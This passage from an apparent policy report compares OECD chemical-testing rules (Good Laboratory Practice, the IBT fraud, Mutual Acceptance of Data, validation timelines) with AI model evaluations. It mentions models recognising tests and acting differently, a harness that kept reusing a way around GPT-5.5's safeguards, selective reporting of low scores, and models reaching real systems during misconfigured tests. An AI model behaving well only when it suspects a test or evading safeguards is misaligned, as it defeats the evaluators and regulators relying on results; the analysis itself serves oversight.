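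Coded samples don't solve this problem, because they only keep the technician from identifying the chemical. An AI evaluator would need to prevent the model from detecting that it is being tested.

### Public protocols and leaked answers

The OECD requires a test's protocol to be public and detailed enough for an independent laboratory to follow it and get equivalent results. The DPRA guideline gives the exact make-up of both peptides, the 6.38% cut-off, and the chemicals a laboratory should practise on. Publishing these details does not make the test less accurate, and it lets outsiders repeat the test and find mistakes in it.

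Publishing an AI evaluation in the same detail can spoil it. If the tasks and answers appear in a model's training data, or the model can find them online during the test, it may score well without having the ability in question. Evaluators call this contamination. Suppose a model can really solve 40% of a set of tasks but has also memorised the answers to a random 30% of them. It will get the memorised 30% right and solve 40% of the rest:

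Score = 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 58%

A regulator who sees 58% cannot calculate the 40% without knowing how much the model memorised. A model can memorise a published test without anyone cheating, because developers train models on huge amounts of internet text, which can easily include the test.

Toxicologists have a related worry, that a test might do well in validation only because its developer had adjusted it to the chemicals used. When a company validates a test similar to an existing one, OECD therefore lets it add chemicals to the official reference list only if it did not use them to develop the test. With contamination, the adjustment is to the AI model being tested, so every new model raises the problem again.

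### What the possible repairs would fix

Evaluators could publish the protocol but keep the tasks secret. They would describe the kind of task, the harness, the scoring rule and the number of attempts, and release a few examples. ARC-AGI-3 does roughly this, with 25 public games and a "Semi-Private" set, which produced Astra's scores in the table. Keeping the tasks secret removes much of the risk of publishing a protocol. But a company that runs its model on its own servers receives every task during the test, so the tasks become less secret with each test unless the company can be trusted to delete them. Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. In the institutes' July 2025 exercise, a hacking task named the wrong file, which an outsider could not have noticed without seeing the task.

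Fresh tasks for each round give better protection, because a model cannot have memorised a task that did not exist when its developer trained it. OpenAI recommends using private or newly written tasks where possible, and checking whether the model can reproduce details of a task before solving it. But each new set is partly a new test. Suppose a model can break into 30% of all the practice networks that evaluators might build. If they build two separate sets of 40, its scores on the two sets would differ by up to about 20 percentage points in 95% of comparisons through chance alone. Evaluators would have to show that successive sets are equally hard, for example by running the same older models on both.

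Neither secret nor fresh tasks would make a new model more like the old ones, or keep its harness the same after the test.

Because of the mismatch between test and use, a test's domain should be narrower. Evaluators could validate a test for language models that run in a harness with compaction, a web browser and a budget of up to 100 million tokens, for example. A result would then cover only systems of that kind. OECD is similarly strict about its defined approaches. Some tests work much like the ones in Guideline No. 497 and might do equally well, but OECD does not allow them as substitutes until their developers have shown that they work in those approaches. ARC Prize has taken a small step toward this by promising to report results from both harnesses and label each one.

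A narrow domain works well for a product whose developer controls the harness, but it is much less useful against deliberate misuse, because an attacker can ignore the limits. OpenAI reports that when experts at the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, they used an OpenAI coding tool to build a custom harness that kept reusing a successful way around them. A regulator would not have learned of that attack from a certificate that covered only standard harnesses.

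Retesting deals with changes over time. OECD recommends reviewing an established test periodically or when new findings raise doubts, and using control samples to detect gradual changes. Similarly, when METR expanded its set of tasks and moved to new evaluation software, it reran models under the new set-up and reported the change. If developers had to retest after each new version or major change of harness, regulators would stop relying on results for systems that no longer exist.

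Retesting produces a new score, but it does not show that the test is accurate for the new model. Evaluators need new reference cases that resemble the model to show this, such as models of similar ability with a known dangerous property, and they would need to keep producing such cases as models improve. Defining the domain narrowly and retesting often can therefore fix much of the problem of systems changing, but only part of the problem of new models not resembling the reference cases.

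None of these repairs stops a model from recognising a test. Even if the model has never seen a task before, an artificial company network or an oddly convenient chance to misbehave could reveal that it is a test. Evaluators can make tasks more realistic and, where developers give them access, read the model's reasoning, but they would still need to know how often the model recognises a test without showing it.

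A model's suspicion that it is being tested does the most damage to reassuring results. If the model breaks into a network or ignores its instructions while it suspects a test, the suspicion is little reason to dismiss what it did. If it fails a task or behaves well, evaluators cannot be sure it would do the same elsewhere. With secret tasks and careful checks for cheating, an AI evaluation could therefore be used much like the DPRA on a poorly soluble chemical, where a regulator can act on a positive result but should not treat a negative one as proof of safety.

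## Good Laboratory Practice and the trustworthiness of a single study

A regulator can act on a positive result only if someone ran the test and reported what happened. Good Laboratory Practice is meant to stop laboratories from mixing up samples, losing records or inventing numbers. American regulators introduced it after learning that they had relied on studies with faults like these.

### Fraud at Industrial Bio-Test

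Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), in Illinois, was the largest private testing laboratory in the United States in the early 1970s. *“Ashamed” to Put His Name to It* (Rosner and Markowitz, 2023) reports that IBT ran about 22,000 toxicology studies, or 35% to 40% of all tests in private American laboratories. The two historians drew on internal documents that came out in lawsuits against Monsanto, IBT's largest customer, and have testified as expert witnesses against Monsanto.

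Monsanto hired IBT to feed rats industrial chemicals called PCBs for two years and see whether the rats developed cancer. Wild rats got into the rooms, bred with escaped laboratory animals, and chewed the feet off rats in cages. Staff replaced dead animals with live ones without recording it. An assistant toxicologist later testified that nobody had weighed the rats at some of the required intervals, and that his supervisor made up the missing weights "out of his head". IBT's draft report described one PCB product as "slightly tumorigenic". A Monsanto manager asked IBT to change this to "does not appear to be carcinogenic", and IBT did.

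The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) noticed inconsistent data in one of IBT's studies in 1976 and began to look at others. In 1981 a grand jury indicted four men over a study of an antibacterial chemical used in soap. The indictment alleged that the report claimed 24 months of data although many animals had been in the study for much less time, and that it understated how many had died.

On 21 October 1983, a court found three former IBT officials guilty of mail fraud and making false statements, according to an Environmental Protection Agency press release (EPA 1983). (Rosner and Markowitz put the convictions in August, but EPA issued its release only 11 days after the date it gives.) EPA had already registered some pesticides based on IBT's data, and many of them needed lengthy retesting.

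### From American rules to the OECD Principles

FDA inspectors found poor practice in other studies too. FDA's *PART I*, a background page on its inspection programme, gives these findings as the reason for the agency's GLP regulations. FDA issued the regulations on 22 December 1978, and they took effect in June 1979. EPA announced similar standards for pesticides and toxic substances on 1 November 1983.

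The rules spread abroad before EPA had finished its own. In 1978 the OECD set up a group of experts, led by the United States, to write an international version. OECD (1998) traces the group's work to regulations that FDA published in 1976, but a 1984 FDA notice shows that the 1976 text was only a proposal. The OECD Council adopted the Principles of Good Laboratory Practice in 1981, as an annex to the decision on Mutual Acceptance of Data. A second group, led by Germany, updated them, and the Council adopted the revision on 26 November 1997.

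### What GLP requires

Before the Spanish laboratory tests a Korean manufacturer's solvent on sheets of skin cells, it has to write a study plan that sets out the study's purpose, the Test Guideline, the dates, the design and any statistical methods. If the laboratory later decides to change the plan, it writes an amendment that gives the reason. If a technician leaves the solvent on for 70 minutes by mistake, the laboratory has to record this as a deviation and assess whether it affected the result. A reader can then distinguish deliberate changes from accidents.

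One person, the study director, is responsible for the whole study. The director signs the plan before work starts and signs the final report to accept responsibility for the validity of the data. In a study at several sites, other scientists can run their own parts, but the director can't delegate overall responsibility.

Standard operating procedures are written instructions for routine work, such as labelling samples, calibrating equipment and backing up computers. The laboratory keeps old versions, so an inspector who visits in 2030 can check which instructions technicians followed in 2026.

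The laboratory must also have a way to verify that the manufacturer sent the right substance. It records the solvent's batch number, purity and stability, and in longer studies it keeps a sample. When an early PCB study went badly, Monsanto sent IBT new samples that it described as cleaned up, hoping for better results. Under GLP, a company can still try again with a purer batch, but the records show how the batches differ.

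Technicians record raw data directly and promptly, and sign and date each entry. If they correct a number, they must leave the old one readable and give the reason for the change. Computer systems keep an audit trail for the same purpose. Someone who wanted to invent a rat's weight would have to forge an entry for a particular day under a particular person's name. This is still possible, but it takes more work and leaves more evidence than filling gaps in a table two years later.

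Quality assurance staff, who take no part in the study, inspect the work and compare the final report with the raw data. They sign a statement listing what they inspected and when. However, they answer to the laboratory's management, so they are not independent of the laboratory. At IBT, the former president was among the four men indicted, and a quality assurance unit that answered to him might not have achieved much.

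GLP also covers buildings and storage. A laboratory needs enough separate rooms to keep its test systems isolated. This rule would have required IBT to keep out the wild rats. When the study ends, the plan, raw data, samples and report go into an archive that only authorised staff can enter. If the laboratory closes and has no legal successor, the archive goes to the company that commissioned the study.

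### How often inspectors visit

These rules depend partly on the chance that an outsider will check. In 1989 the OECD Council required member countries to monitor laboratories through inspections and audits of individual studies. An inspector auditing a study can trace a figure in the final report back to the original entry.

In the United States such visits are rare. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that EPA inspected between 51 and 80 laboratories a year from 2009 to 2013, out of an estimated 1,400 that had tested pesticides. At that rate, each laboratory would be inspected once every 18 to 27 years on average. GAO's *Pesticide Safety* (2014) also reports that most inspections took place after EPA had decided whether to register the pesticide. Over five years EPA did not deny or revoke any registration because of an inspection,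 although it made some companies repeat studies. Laboratories were among those who complained about the lack of inspections, because they can lose business at home and abroad if they haven't been inspected.

In the year to September 2025, EPA carried out 70 inspections and audited 179 studies, according to slides by an EPA official (Armstead, 2026, *EPA Good Laboratory Practice Program Regulatory Update*). About half of the inspections were at field sites, and only 4%, or about three, were at toxicology laboratories. The programme has three inspectors.

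Inspectors found problems at 25 of the 70 facilities. Some were small, such as a thermometer not calibrated against the right standard. Others were faults GLP is meant to prevent, including missing raw data and final reports that did not match the raw data. Armstead points out that the EPA scientists who review a pesticide see only the final report, so they cannot notice such a mismatch. The inspections show that faults of this kind persist more than 40 years after the rules came in, but EPA does not choose laboratories at random, so 25 in 70 is not an estimate for laboratories in general.

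Laboratories also get some warning before an EPA audit. Armstead advises them to tell sponsors which studies EPA will audit, gather the raw data and hold a rehearsal. The warning gives laboratories time to find their records, but a dishonest one could also use that time to alter them.

### Good records and bad designs

A study can follow GLP in every detail and still be unable to detect the harm. Suppose a chemical causes a rare tumour in 5% of the rats that eat it. If a laboratory feeds it to ten rats, the chance that none of them develops the tumour is:

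0.95¹⁰ = 60%

With 50 rats, the chance of missing the tumour falls to about 8%. The study of ten rats would probably miss it even with a signed plan, complete records and a well-kept archive. GLP requires the plan to describe the design, but it does not set a minimum number of animals or require the test to be relevant to people. The Test Guideline and validation cover those matters.

The best-known argument over this limit concerns bisphenol A, an ingredient of some plastics and the linings of some food cans. In the late 2000s, regulators in the United States and Europe considered people's usual exposure safe, relying heavily on a few large GLP studies paid for by industry. A group of academic scientists objected that the regulators had given too little weight to many university studies that reported effects at low doses. Most of those studies did not follow GLP. The scientists argued that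 GLP shows only that a laboratory kept good records, and that some of the GLP studies used methods or animals that were insensitive to hormone-like chemicals. They considered peer review and replication by independent laboratories better signs of quality.

The regulators replied that they had also considered the university studies. They gave many of these studies less weight because they used few animals, tested a single dose, or injected a chemical that people mostly swallow. The regulators also valued being able to check the raw data, which university scientists seldom submitted.

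The critics were right that GLP is a poor way to decide which studies deserve attention, because good records are not evidence of a sensitive design. But the regulators' reasons about dose and number of animals also concern design and would apply with or without GLP. The regulators also had a point about raw data, because peer reviewers usually see only a manuscript and could not have discovered from IBT's reports alone that nobody had weighed the rats.

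Some critics want more than a change in the weight given to GLP. ENSSER, a European network of scientists, argues in a letter that the conflict of interest remains as long as industry and the laboratories it hires carry out the tests, and that governments should have set up an independent system after IBT. GLP does leave this conflict in place. It would have made the invented weights easier to discover, but it might not have stopped Monsanto from asking for a milder description of a tumour finding in a draft. Quality assurance staff check that the reported results match the data, and whether a result is "slightly tumorigenic" is partly a matter of interpretation.

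### What AI developers disclose about their tests

AI developers usually publish their safety evaluations in a model report, also called a system card, when they release a model. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for what these reports should contain. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, companies and civil society. The first version covers benchmarks, or fixed sets of questions and tasks, that test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

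STREAM has six groups of criteria:

- what threat the evaluation is relevant to, and what score would suggest that the model is or is not dangerous;
- how the evaluators built the test and graded the answers;
- which version of the model they tested, with which safeguards on, and how they elicited its best performance;
- the scores, their uncertainty and the number of runs;
- how people, or some other comparison, did on the same test;
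- what the developer concludes, and what result would have changed its mind.

In October 2025, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti used the standard in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* to assess reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most evaluations, two of them graded the report separately and all three then settled any disagreements. They also invited the companies to comment. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by at least one report, and eight were fully met by at least one. But no single evaluation came close to meeting that many. The best-documented evaluation in the Gemini report at least partly met 5 of the 19 criteria that applied to it, and the best in the Claude report met 11 of 23. The o3 report met 11 of 20 for one evaluation and 8 of 22 for another.

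None of the three reports met the remaining seven criteria. None gave an example question from its benchmarks, described the elicitation in full, or specified a result that would have disproved its conclusions.

One of the omissions hid a real difference between models. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting in virology, which suggests no progress. The company had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's developer, SecureBio, had both models pick every correct answer, which is harder, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated which version it used, but not how the choice might affect the result. (SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out.)

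The Gemini report compared the model with earlier Gemini models but not with people. Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts and found that Gemini beat them on three of six tests and was plausibly level on the other three. One of the human scores came from a harder version of the test than Gemini took, so that comparison favors Gemini. Even so, a comparison with experts is much more useful to a regulator than a comparison with earlier models.

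All three researchers had helped write STREAM, so other graders might have been more lenient. The three reports came out before the standard. They were among the most detailed of their time, so the typical report was probably worse.

A newer and larger study, *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, the published record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time.

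### How much of GLP a reporting standard covers

A missing setting in a published report does not prove that the developer failed to record it. A GLP laboratory does not publish its notebooks either. The difference is that GLP requires the notebooks to exist and lets an inspector read them. McCaslin and colleagues say plainly that STREAM addresses the quality of reporting and not the quality of the evaluations. It is therefore closest to GLP's rules on the final report, and its checklist leaves most of the other requirements alone:

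| GLP requirement | Counterpart in an AI evaluation | In STREAM's checklist? |
|---|---|---|
| Study plan | Tasks, harness, number of attempts and scoring rule, fixed and dated before the test | Only whether the developer registered in advance what would disprove its conclusions |
| Study director | One named person who signs the result | No |
| Standard operating procedures | Written routines for set-up, elicitation, grading and crashed runs | Partly, as descriptions of elicitation and grading |
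| Identity of the test item | Exact model version and active safeguards | Yes |
| Raw data | Full transcripts of every run, including failures | No, only summary scores and the number of runs |
| Quality assurance | Someone outside the team checks the report against the transcripts | No |
| Separate facilities | A test environment cut off from real systems | No |
| Archive | Stored transcripts, harness and copy of the model | No |
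| Government inspection | An official who can examine the records | No |

A developer could therefore satisfy STREAM with numbers it had made up. However, one provision resembles outside inspection. A developer that withholds details because they could help someone build a weapon should show them to a third party, such as an AI safety institute, and include that party's statement in the report.

Facility control is needed to keep a test separate from the outside world, as well as to get an accurate score. That separation failed when Anthropic's models reached the systems of real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, which the company disclosed in July 2026.

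### What evaluators could adopt now

Most of these requirements do not depend on whether the test is valid. A developer can keep every transcript from the 40 practice networks without knowing whether success there predicts success against a hospital. In chemical testing, GLP came before agreed principles for validation. FDA's GLP rules took effect in 1979, and the workshop in Solna agreed on principles for validating a test in 1996. In the meantime, laboratories followed GLP while using methods that nobody had formally validated.

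Saving every run is probably the most valuable change for the effort it takes. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of breaking into each of the 40 networks, and the developer runs the whole set five times, with one attempt per network in each run. The average score will be about 12. A developer who wants the model to look safe could report only the lowest of the five scores, which will usually be 8 or 9. Nobody could detect this from the report, because that run really happened. If the harness saved every run automatically and the plan fixed the number of runs in advance, an outsider could see that four were missing from the report.

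AI evaluators have some advantages over toxicologists in documenting a study. Software can log every command a model sends, whereas a technician has to write down each rat's weight. A digital fingerprint of the model file can show which version the evaluators tested. Developers would have to pay for storage and protect transcripts that contain dangerous information, but they have faced both problems before.

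Evaluators often find the best elicitation prompt by trying many, so they could explore first, then write the study plan and do the runs that count. If they found a fault halfway through, they could amend the plan under GLP as long as they gave a reason and kept the earlier results. When the institutes corrected Singapore's score on the mathematics test, for example, they published both figures. For short, routine studies, GLP also allows a laboratory to write one general plan and add a supplement for each study. An evaluator who runs the same test on every new model could do this too, which would help with the tight release schedules that McCaslin and colleagues describe.

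Appointing a study director takes almost no resources. Basic quality assurance needs only a colleague who did not work on the evaluation and has a day or two to compare the report with the transcripts. Before each test, someone could also confirm that the harness can't reach outside systems.

People might treat a well-documented evaluation as a valid one, as critics accused regulators of doing with bisphenol A. A developer could reduce that risk by stating what the records show separately from any evidence that the test predicts harm.

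Developers can adopt every requirement by themselves except government inspection, which needs officials with the legal right to see the records. Internal checks can catch copying errors and missing runs, but they are weak protection when the managers who receive the findings want a different result.

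## Mutual Acceptance of Data between countries

A regulator in Canada who receives a report from a laboratory in India usually can't visit the laboratory and read its records, but an Indian inspector can. Under Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD), each government therefore vouches for the laboratories on its own territory. The OECD Council established MAD through three acts, adopted in 1981, 1989 and 1997.

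### Who has to accept what

OECD's *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981) requires countries to accept data produced under Test Guidelines and GLP. It recommends, but does not require, that countries use the guidelines and GLP in their own testing. A country can therefore let its companies use other methods at home, but other countries don't have to accept the results.

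Each country still decides which tests to require. Japan could require a fish study that Canada doesn't. But if a company has already had that study done in Canada under a Test Guideline and GLP, Japan can't require the company to repeat it.

Every new Test Guideline adds to the test data that countries must accept. In April 2018 the Council authorised the OECD's chemicals committee to amend the guidelines itself, since the changes are technical. The journal article *Mutual acceptance of data* explains that the OECD works by consensus, so a country can still object before it is bound.

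The 1981 Decision did not specify how to check that laboratories followed GLP. The 1989 act required inspections and, according to the Government of Canada, limited the duty of acceptance to data from countries with a monitoring authority. For the eight years in between, governments promised to accept each other's data without a binding inspection system.

The 1997 act let countries outside the OECD join. A newcomer starts as a provisional adherent, which has to accept other countries' data while it works with OECD members to bring its own monitoring up to standard (Modern Diplomacy, *Thailand joins OECD agreement on mutual acceptance of chemical safety data*, 2020). The others have to accept its data only when it becomes a full adherent. This gives the newcomer a good reason to finish the process, because until then its laboratories face foreign competition at home without a guaranteed market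 abroad.

In June 2021, the OECD listed seven non-member countries as full adherents, which brought the total to 45 with the OECD's 38 members. The seven were Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand. A country's adherence may cover only some types of chemical. According to the OECD, Argentina's monitoring programme covers industrial chemicals, pesticides and biocides (products such as disinfectants), so other countries don't have to accept studies of cosmetic ingredients done there. China is neither an OECD member nor on the 2021 list.

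### One pesticide study in three markets

Suppose a company develops a new fungicide and hires a laboratory in India to feed it to rats for two years. The laboratory follows the relevant Test Guideline and works under GLP. The company then files the report in Canada, Japan and the EU.

Each authority can check that the laboratory used a Test Guideline and is covered by India's monitoring programme. If both are true, none of the three can reject the study for having been done in India or demand that the company repeat it locally. If the company had used a laboratory in China, each authority could have decided whether to accept the study.

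The authorities then have to interpret the study. Suppose the rats ate 2, 10 or 50 milligrams of fungicide per kilogram of body weight each day. At 2 milligrams, they showed no effects. At 10, their livers grew heavier, but the cells looked healthy. At 50, the liver cells were damaged.

Regulators commonly take the highest dose that did no harm and divide it by 100, to allow for differences between rats and people and between one person and another. Canadian assessors might count a heavier liver as harm, while Japanese assessors might see it as a harmless adjustment to the extra work of breaking down the fungicide:

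| | Highest dose without harm | Acceptable daily intake | For a 60 kg person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 2 mg/kg | 0.02 mg/kg | 1.2 mg |
| Japan | 10 mg/kg | 0.1 mg/kg | 6 mg |

Canada might then ban a use of the fungicide that Japan allows. Neither country would be breaking the agreement, because the OECD leaves the interpretation of a study to whoever receives it.

Separating data from conclusions probably made MAD much easier to agree on. Governments that accept foreign data still decide which products to allow, whereas accepting each other's conclusions would have required them to agree on how cautious to be.

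The drawback is that several governments review the same evidence. They can also share their reviews, but this is voluntary. OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* estimates that a full review of a new pesticide takes a government 1.95 person-years, and that starting from another country's review saves 1.02 of them.

### What the agreement saves

OECD's latest estimate, from 2019, is that governments and industry save about €309.5 million a year. People often credit the whole sum to MAD, but it covers the OECD's entire environment, health and safety programme. In practice the difference is small, because most of the money comes from tests that companies do not have to repeat:

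| Source of savings or costs | € million a year |
|---|---|
| No repeat tests of new pesticides | 206.9 |
| No repeat tests of new biocides | 61.3 |
| No repeat tests of new industrial chemicals | 44.7 |
| No repeat tests of existing industrial chemicals | 0.8 |
| Common formats for pesticide applications and reviews | 4.2 |
| Running the programme | −8.4 |
| Net savings | 309.5 |

The estimate rests on surveys of governments and companies in April 2018. For pesticides, OECD assumed that 11 new ones reach the market each year, that testing each costs €21.5 million, and that companies sell each in an average of 3.5 regions of the world. It also assumed that, without common rules, each further region would reject 35% of the data and require new tests:

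Savings = 11 × €21.5 million × 2.5 further regions × 0.35 = €206.9 million

For a single pesticide like the fungicide, this comes to €18.8 million on top of the original €21.5 million.

The 35% is the weakest number in the calculation, because it comes from asking companies that benefit from the agreement what would happen without it. If the true figure were 20%, the savings on pesticides would fall to €118 million. The OECD considers 35% conservative, because it implies that countries would accept 65% of data from methods that differ from their own. That seems fair, and the true figure could well be higher.

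However, OECD probably underestimated the costs. It counted its own staff and delegates' time and travel, but not the inspectors who monitor laboratories or the extra work that GLP creates for the laboratories. Some of the omitted costs would exist anyway, since countries would presumably have had their own quality rules.

The OECD estimates that its programme also spares about 32,700 animals a year from tests of new industrial chemicals, and it attributes 22,800 of them to MAD.

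### How governments check each other

Canada's confidence in the Indian study depends on India's inspectors, so other countries check the inspectors. OECD's *Good Laboratory Practice and Compliance Monitoring* (2023) reports that evaluators visit each national monitoring programme every ten years. In 2022 they made seven visits, including to India, Korea and the US EPA. A country can have more than one programme, and the visit to France that year, for example, covered only industrial chemicals.

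Evaluators visit a programme only once every ten years, and they assess the programme rather than every laboratory under it. An American pesticide laboratory might wait 18 years or more for an inspection, and evaluators could visit EPA once or even twice in that time.

If inspectors find that a laboratory broke GLP rules in a study, the study no longer meets the conditions of the 1981 Decision, and other countries can refuse it. The company may then have to pay for the work again. Even if nobody has found a fault, an authority in one EU member state that has good reason to suspect a study from another can ask that state's authority for more information before deciding whether to accept it.

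Under OECD rules, other countries need not accept data from a country whose monitoring has not passed evaluation. A failed evaluation would hurt even the country's careful laboratories, because exporters would take their studies elsewhere. Good laboratories therefore have a commercial reason to want competent inspectors.

### Which of the conditions hold for AI

MAD came about partly because companies and governments both wanted to avoid paying for the same test twice, and governments were making such tests harder to avoid. According to OECD, its Council decided in December 1982 that members should have enough information to assess a new chemical's hazards before it goes on sale. OECD countries produced about 80% of the world's chemicals at the time, so an agreement among them covered most of the industry. Companies still value MAD. *Chemicals Committee*, a page from Business at OECD, which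 represents companies at the OECD, cites the savings from avoiding duplicate data requirements as a reason the work matters.

AI developers would have a similar interest in mutual acceptance if several governments each required their own tests before a release. A month's delay could cost a developer far more than the tests. But few governments have such requirements yet, so there are few duplicate tests to eliminate.

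AI evaluation currently suffers more from too little repetition than from too much. Reuel and colleagues found that two parties rarely report a score for the same model and benchmark. If countries had been required to accept the first result, Singapore's uncorrected score on the mathematics test could have gone on file in Washington and London. People need to repeat a test to find out whether laboratories get the same answer, and repeating it is mostly a waste only once they know that laboratories do.

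The first Test Guidelines were attached to the 1981 Decision, so governments could see which methods' data they were agreeing to accept. Governments have no such agreement for any AI evaluation, and the joint tests showed how differently separate teams can set up nominally the same evaluation.

MAD also relies on inspectors being able to visit the facility, as they can with a toxicology laboratory. An AI evaluation may run on rented servers in several countries, and the developer may hold the records. Toxicologists have started to face this problem too. By 2023 the OECD's working group on GLP had drafted guidance for laboratories that keep their data in the cloud, including what inspectors will expect to see. Something similar could work for AI, though governments would first need inspectors with a legal right to the records.

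The last condition, a stable test substance, is the hardest to reproduce for AI. If a developer tested a model in Singapore in March and sold an updated version in Tokyo in June, Japan would be accepting data about a different product. A duty to accept AI results would have to apply to an exact version and set-up, and lapse when either changed in a way that matters.

Even an identical model may not be equally safe in every country. Lye burns skin in both Canada and Korea, but a model might refuse a harmful request in English and comply with it in Korean. An English-language test that is good evidence of the model's safety in Canada could then be poor evidence of its safety in Korea.

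### The international AI network

The network that ran the joint tests is the closest thing to an international body for AI evaluations. Its members founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK AI Security Institute lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

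In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government said the "re-focus" reflected the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) drew attention to the removal of "safety" from the name. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes a shift from a narrower interest in institutional safety frameworks to rigorous and comparable methods.

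The new name fits what the members do, which is compare methods, run tests together and share good practice. The United Kingdom coordinates the work. The members met again in Seoul in 2026, alongside a machine-learning conference.

Their stated aim is to build internationally recognised ways of measuring AI, which is roughly what scientists do in the early stages of a Test Guideline. The network has no counterpart to the 1981 Decision:

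| | MAD | AI network |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 38 OECD countries and seven full adherents | Nine countries and the EU |
| Legal basis | Binding decisions of the OECD Council | Voluntary cooperation |
| Common methods | More than 160 | Shared good practice, but no binding test methods |
| Checks on those who run tests | National inspectors, evaluated every ten years | None |
| Duty to accept results | Yes, under stated conditions | None |

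If Japan's institute tests a model and finds it safe, the American institute can ignore the result, repeat the test or rely on it. That freedom is sensible for now, because no one knows much about how reproducible these tests are. But it also means that taking part in the first test gives a developer no legal right to avoid a second.

All of the ten members except Kenya already take part in MAD, so distrust between members does not seem to be the main obstacle. Seven belong to the OECD, Singapore is a full adherent, and the EU, then the European Economic Community, agreed in July 1989 to accept the act on GLP monitoring. These governments have relied on each other's chemical data for years, so they would be a natural group to start with if AI evaluations became reliable enough.

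### Secrets and absent countries

The OECD's legal instruments on chemicals include rules for exchanging chemical companies' confidential data, so an authority can use a study without publishing it. Governments could probably treat AI developers' trade secrets in much the same way.

National security is a bigger problem. If American officials used classified information to test whether a model can help design a weapon, they might tell Japan that the model passed but refuse to show the questions, the answers or the scoring rule. Japan would have a conclusion without data, the reverse of what MAD provides. It could not reinterpret the result, as Canada did with the rats' livers, or check whether the test was any good.

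Governments may also want to keep some AI evaluation results to themselves. Evidence that a fungicide enlarges rats' livers is rarely useful to an intelligence agency, but a government that discovered a model could break into well-defended networks might prefer to exploit that ability before telling anyone.

As a compromise, governments could share warnings more readily than reassurances. If the British institute reported that a model had broken into a realistic network, other countries could delay its release while they investigated, even without the full details. They would ask for much more evidence before accepting a report that a model was harmless. But a government could abuse this system by issuing a vague warning about a foreign competitor's model. MAD was partly meant to prevent such trade barriers, which it does by making countries consider data that others can examine. Secret warnings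 would need a similar check, such as letting a few cleared experts from other countries see the evidence.

Some important countries are also outside the AI network. India is a full adherent to MAD but not a member of the network, and China, which has several leading AI developers, belongs to neither. People in member countries can still download and use Chinese models, so agreement among the ten members would leave a large gap. Members could test those models when the weights are public, which is easier than arranging to inspect a foreign laboratory. They would need a company's cooperation to test models that run only on its own servers.

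Provisional adherence is one way to bring in outsiders gradually. A country could start by accepting the members' results while the members examined how its institute ran tests. This worked for chemicals partly because full adherents gained a guarantee that other countries would accept their laboratories' data. The AI network cannot offer a similar guarantee until its members agree to accept each other's results.

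## How long validation takes and what has been done to shorten it

Governments have to accept each other's data only if the OECD has adopted a Test Guideline for the method, so a good new test can go largely unused for years. Of the five cases below, the four that succeeded took between 9 and 17 years to get from a first publication to a guideline:

| Method | First published | Validation and review | OECD guideline | Total |
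|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human skin model for corrosion | By 1995 | ECVAM study in 1996–97, endorsed in 1998 | 2004 | About 9 years |
| Local lymph node assay, the mouse test for skin allergy | 1986 | Trials between laboratories from 1991, ICCVAM panel in 1998 | 2002 | 16 years |
| Two eye tests, on cow corneas and chicken eyes | 1992 (cow) and 1993 (chicken) | ICCVAM panel in 2005, mostly on existing data | 2009 | 17 and 16 years |
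| Defined approaches for skin allergy | 2012 | OECD expert group, 2017–21 | 2021, updated 2025 | 9 years |
| MCF-7 cell test for oestrogen-like effects | Entered validation in 2004 | Stopped in 2011 | None | 7 years without a guideline |

First publication is a rough starting point for measuring how long validation takes, because scientists often publish a method long before anyone considers it for regulation. The time from publication to review also varied most. ICCVAM's panel met 12 years after publication for the mouse test and 13 years after for the cow-cornea test, but ECVAM endorsed the skin model about three years after its smaller study appeared. The time from review to guideline varied less. It was four years for the mouse and cow-cornea tests and six for the skin model.

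The Rose Sheet's *Global animal testing alternatives* (2009), a trade newsletter item, describes the OECD's adoption of the two eye tests, which use material from slaughterhouses, as its "fastest ever". It credits ICCVAM's thorough evaluation and help from validation bodies in Europe and Japan. American agencies had accepted the tests in 2008, and the OECD followed about a year later. "Fastest ever" must refer to the time between these two decisions, since both tests had already been in print for at least 16 years.

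The MCF-7 test uses human breast cancer cells that multiply when they meet oestrogen-like chemicals. Harrill (2025), in *International harmonization of test method validation*, puts the cost of ICCVAM's attempt to validate it at more than $4 million. It ended because laboratories could not reproduce each other's results, and the cause seems to have been a fairly minor difference in procedure. At a 2025 meeting of ICCVAM's scientific advisers, one of them asked whether anyone had since fixed the problem. According to SACATM's *Summary Minutes* (2025), ICCVAM's executive director replied that the team had found a probable cause but that the money had run out, and that other problems might have followed. (A commentary on ring trials puts the end of the work slightly later, after 2012.)

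*Updates to OECD Guidance Document 34* (Kovatch, 2024) gives approximate durations for the steps from a proposal to an approved guideline. If none overlap, the shortest durations add up to 40 months and the longest to 93 months, or nearly eight years. These figures do not include delays caused by a shortage of money or experts, or by a lead country losing interest.

### The US endocrine screening programme

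Slow validation can also delay what a law requires. In July 1996 Congress passed the Food Quality Protection Act, which required the EPA to screen pesticides for oestrogen-like effects in people. The EPA had two years to develop a screening programme and three to start it. The programme had to use "appropriate validated test systems", but hardly any existed for these effects.

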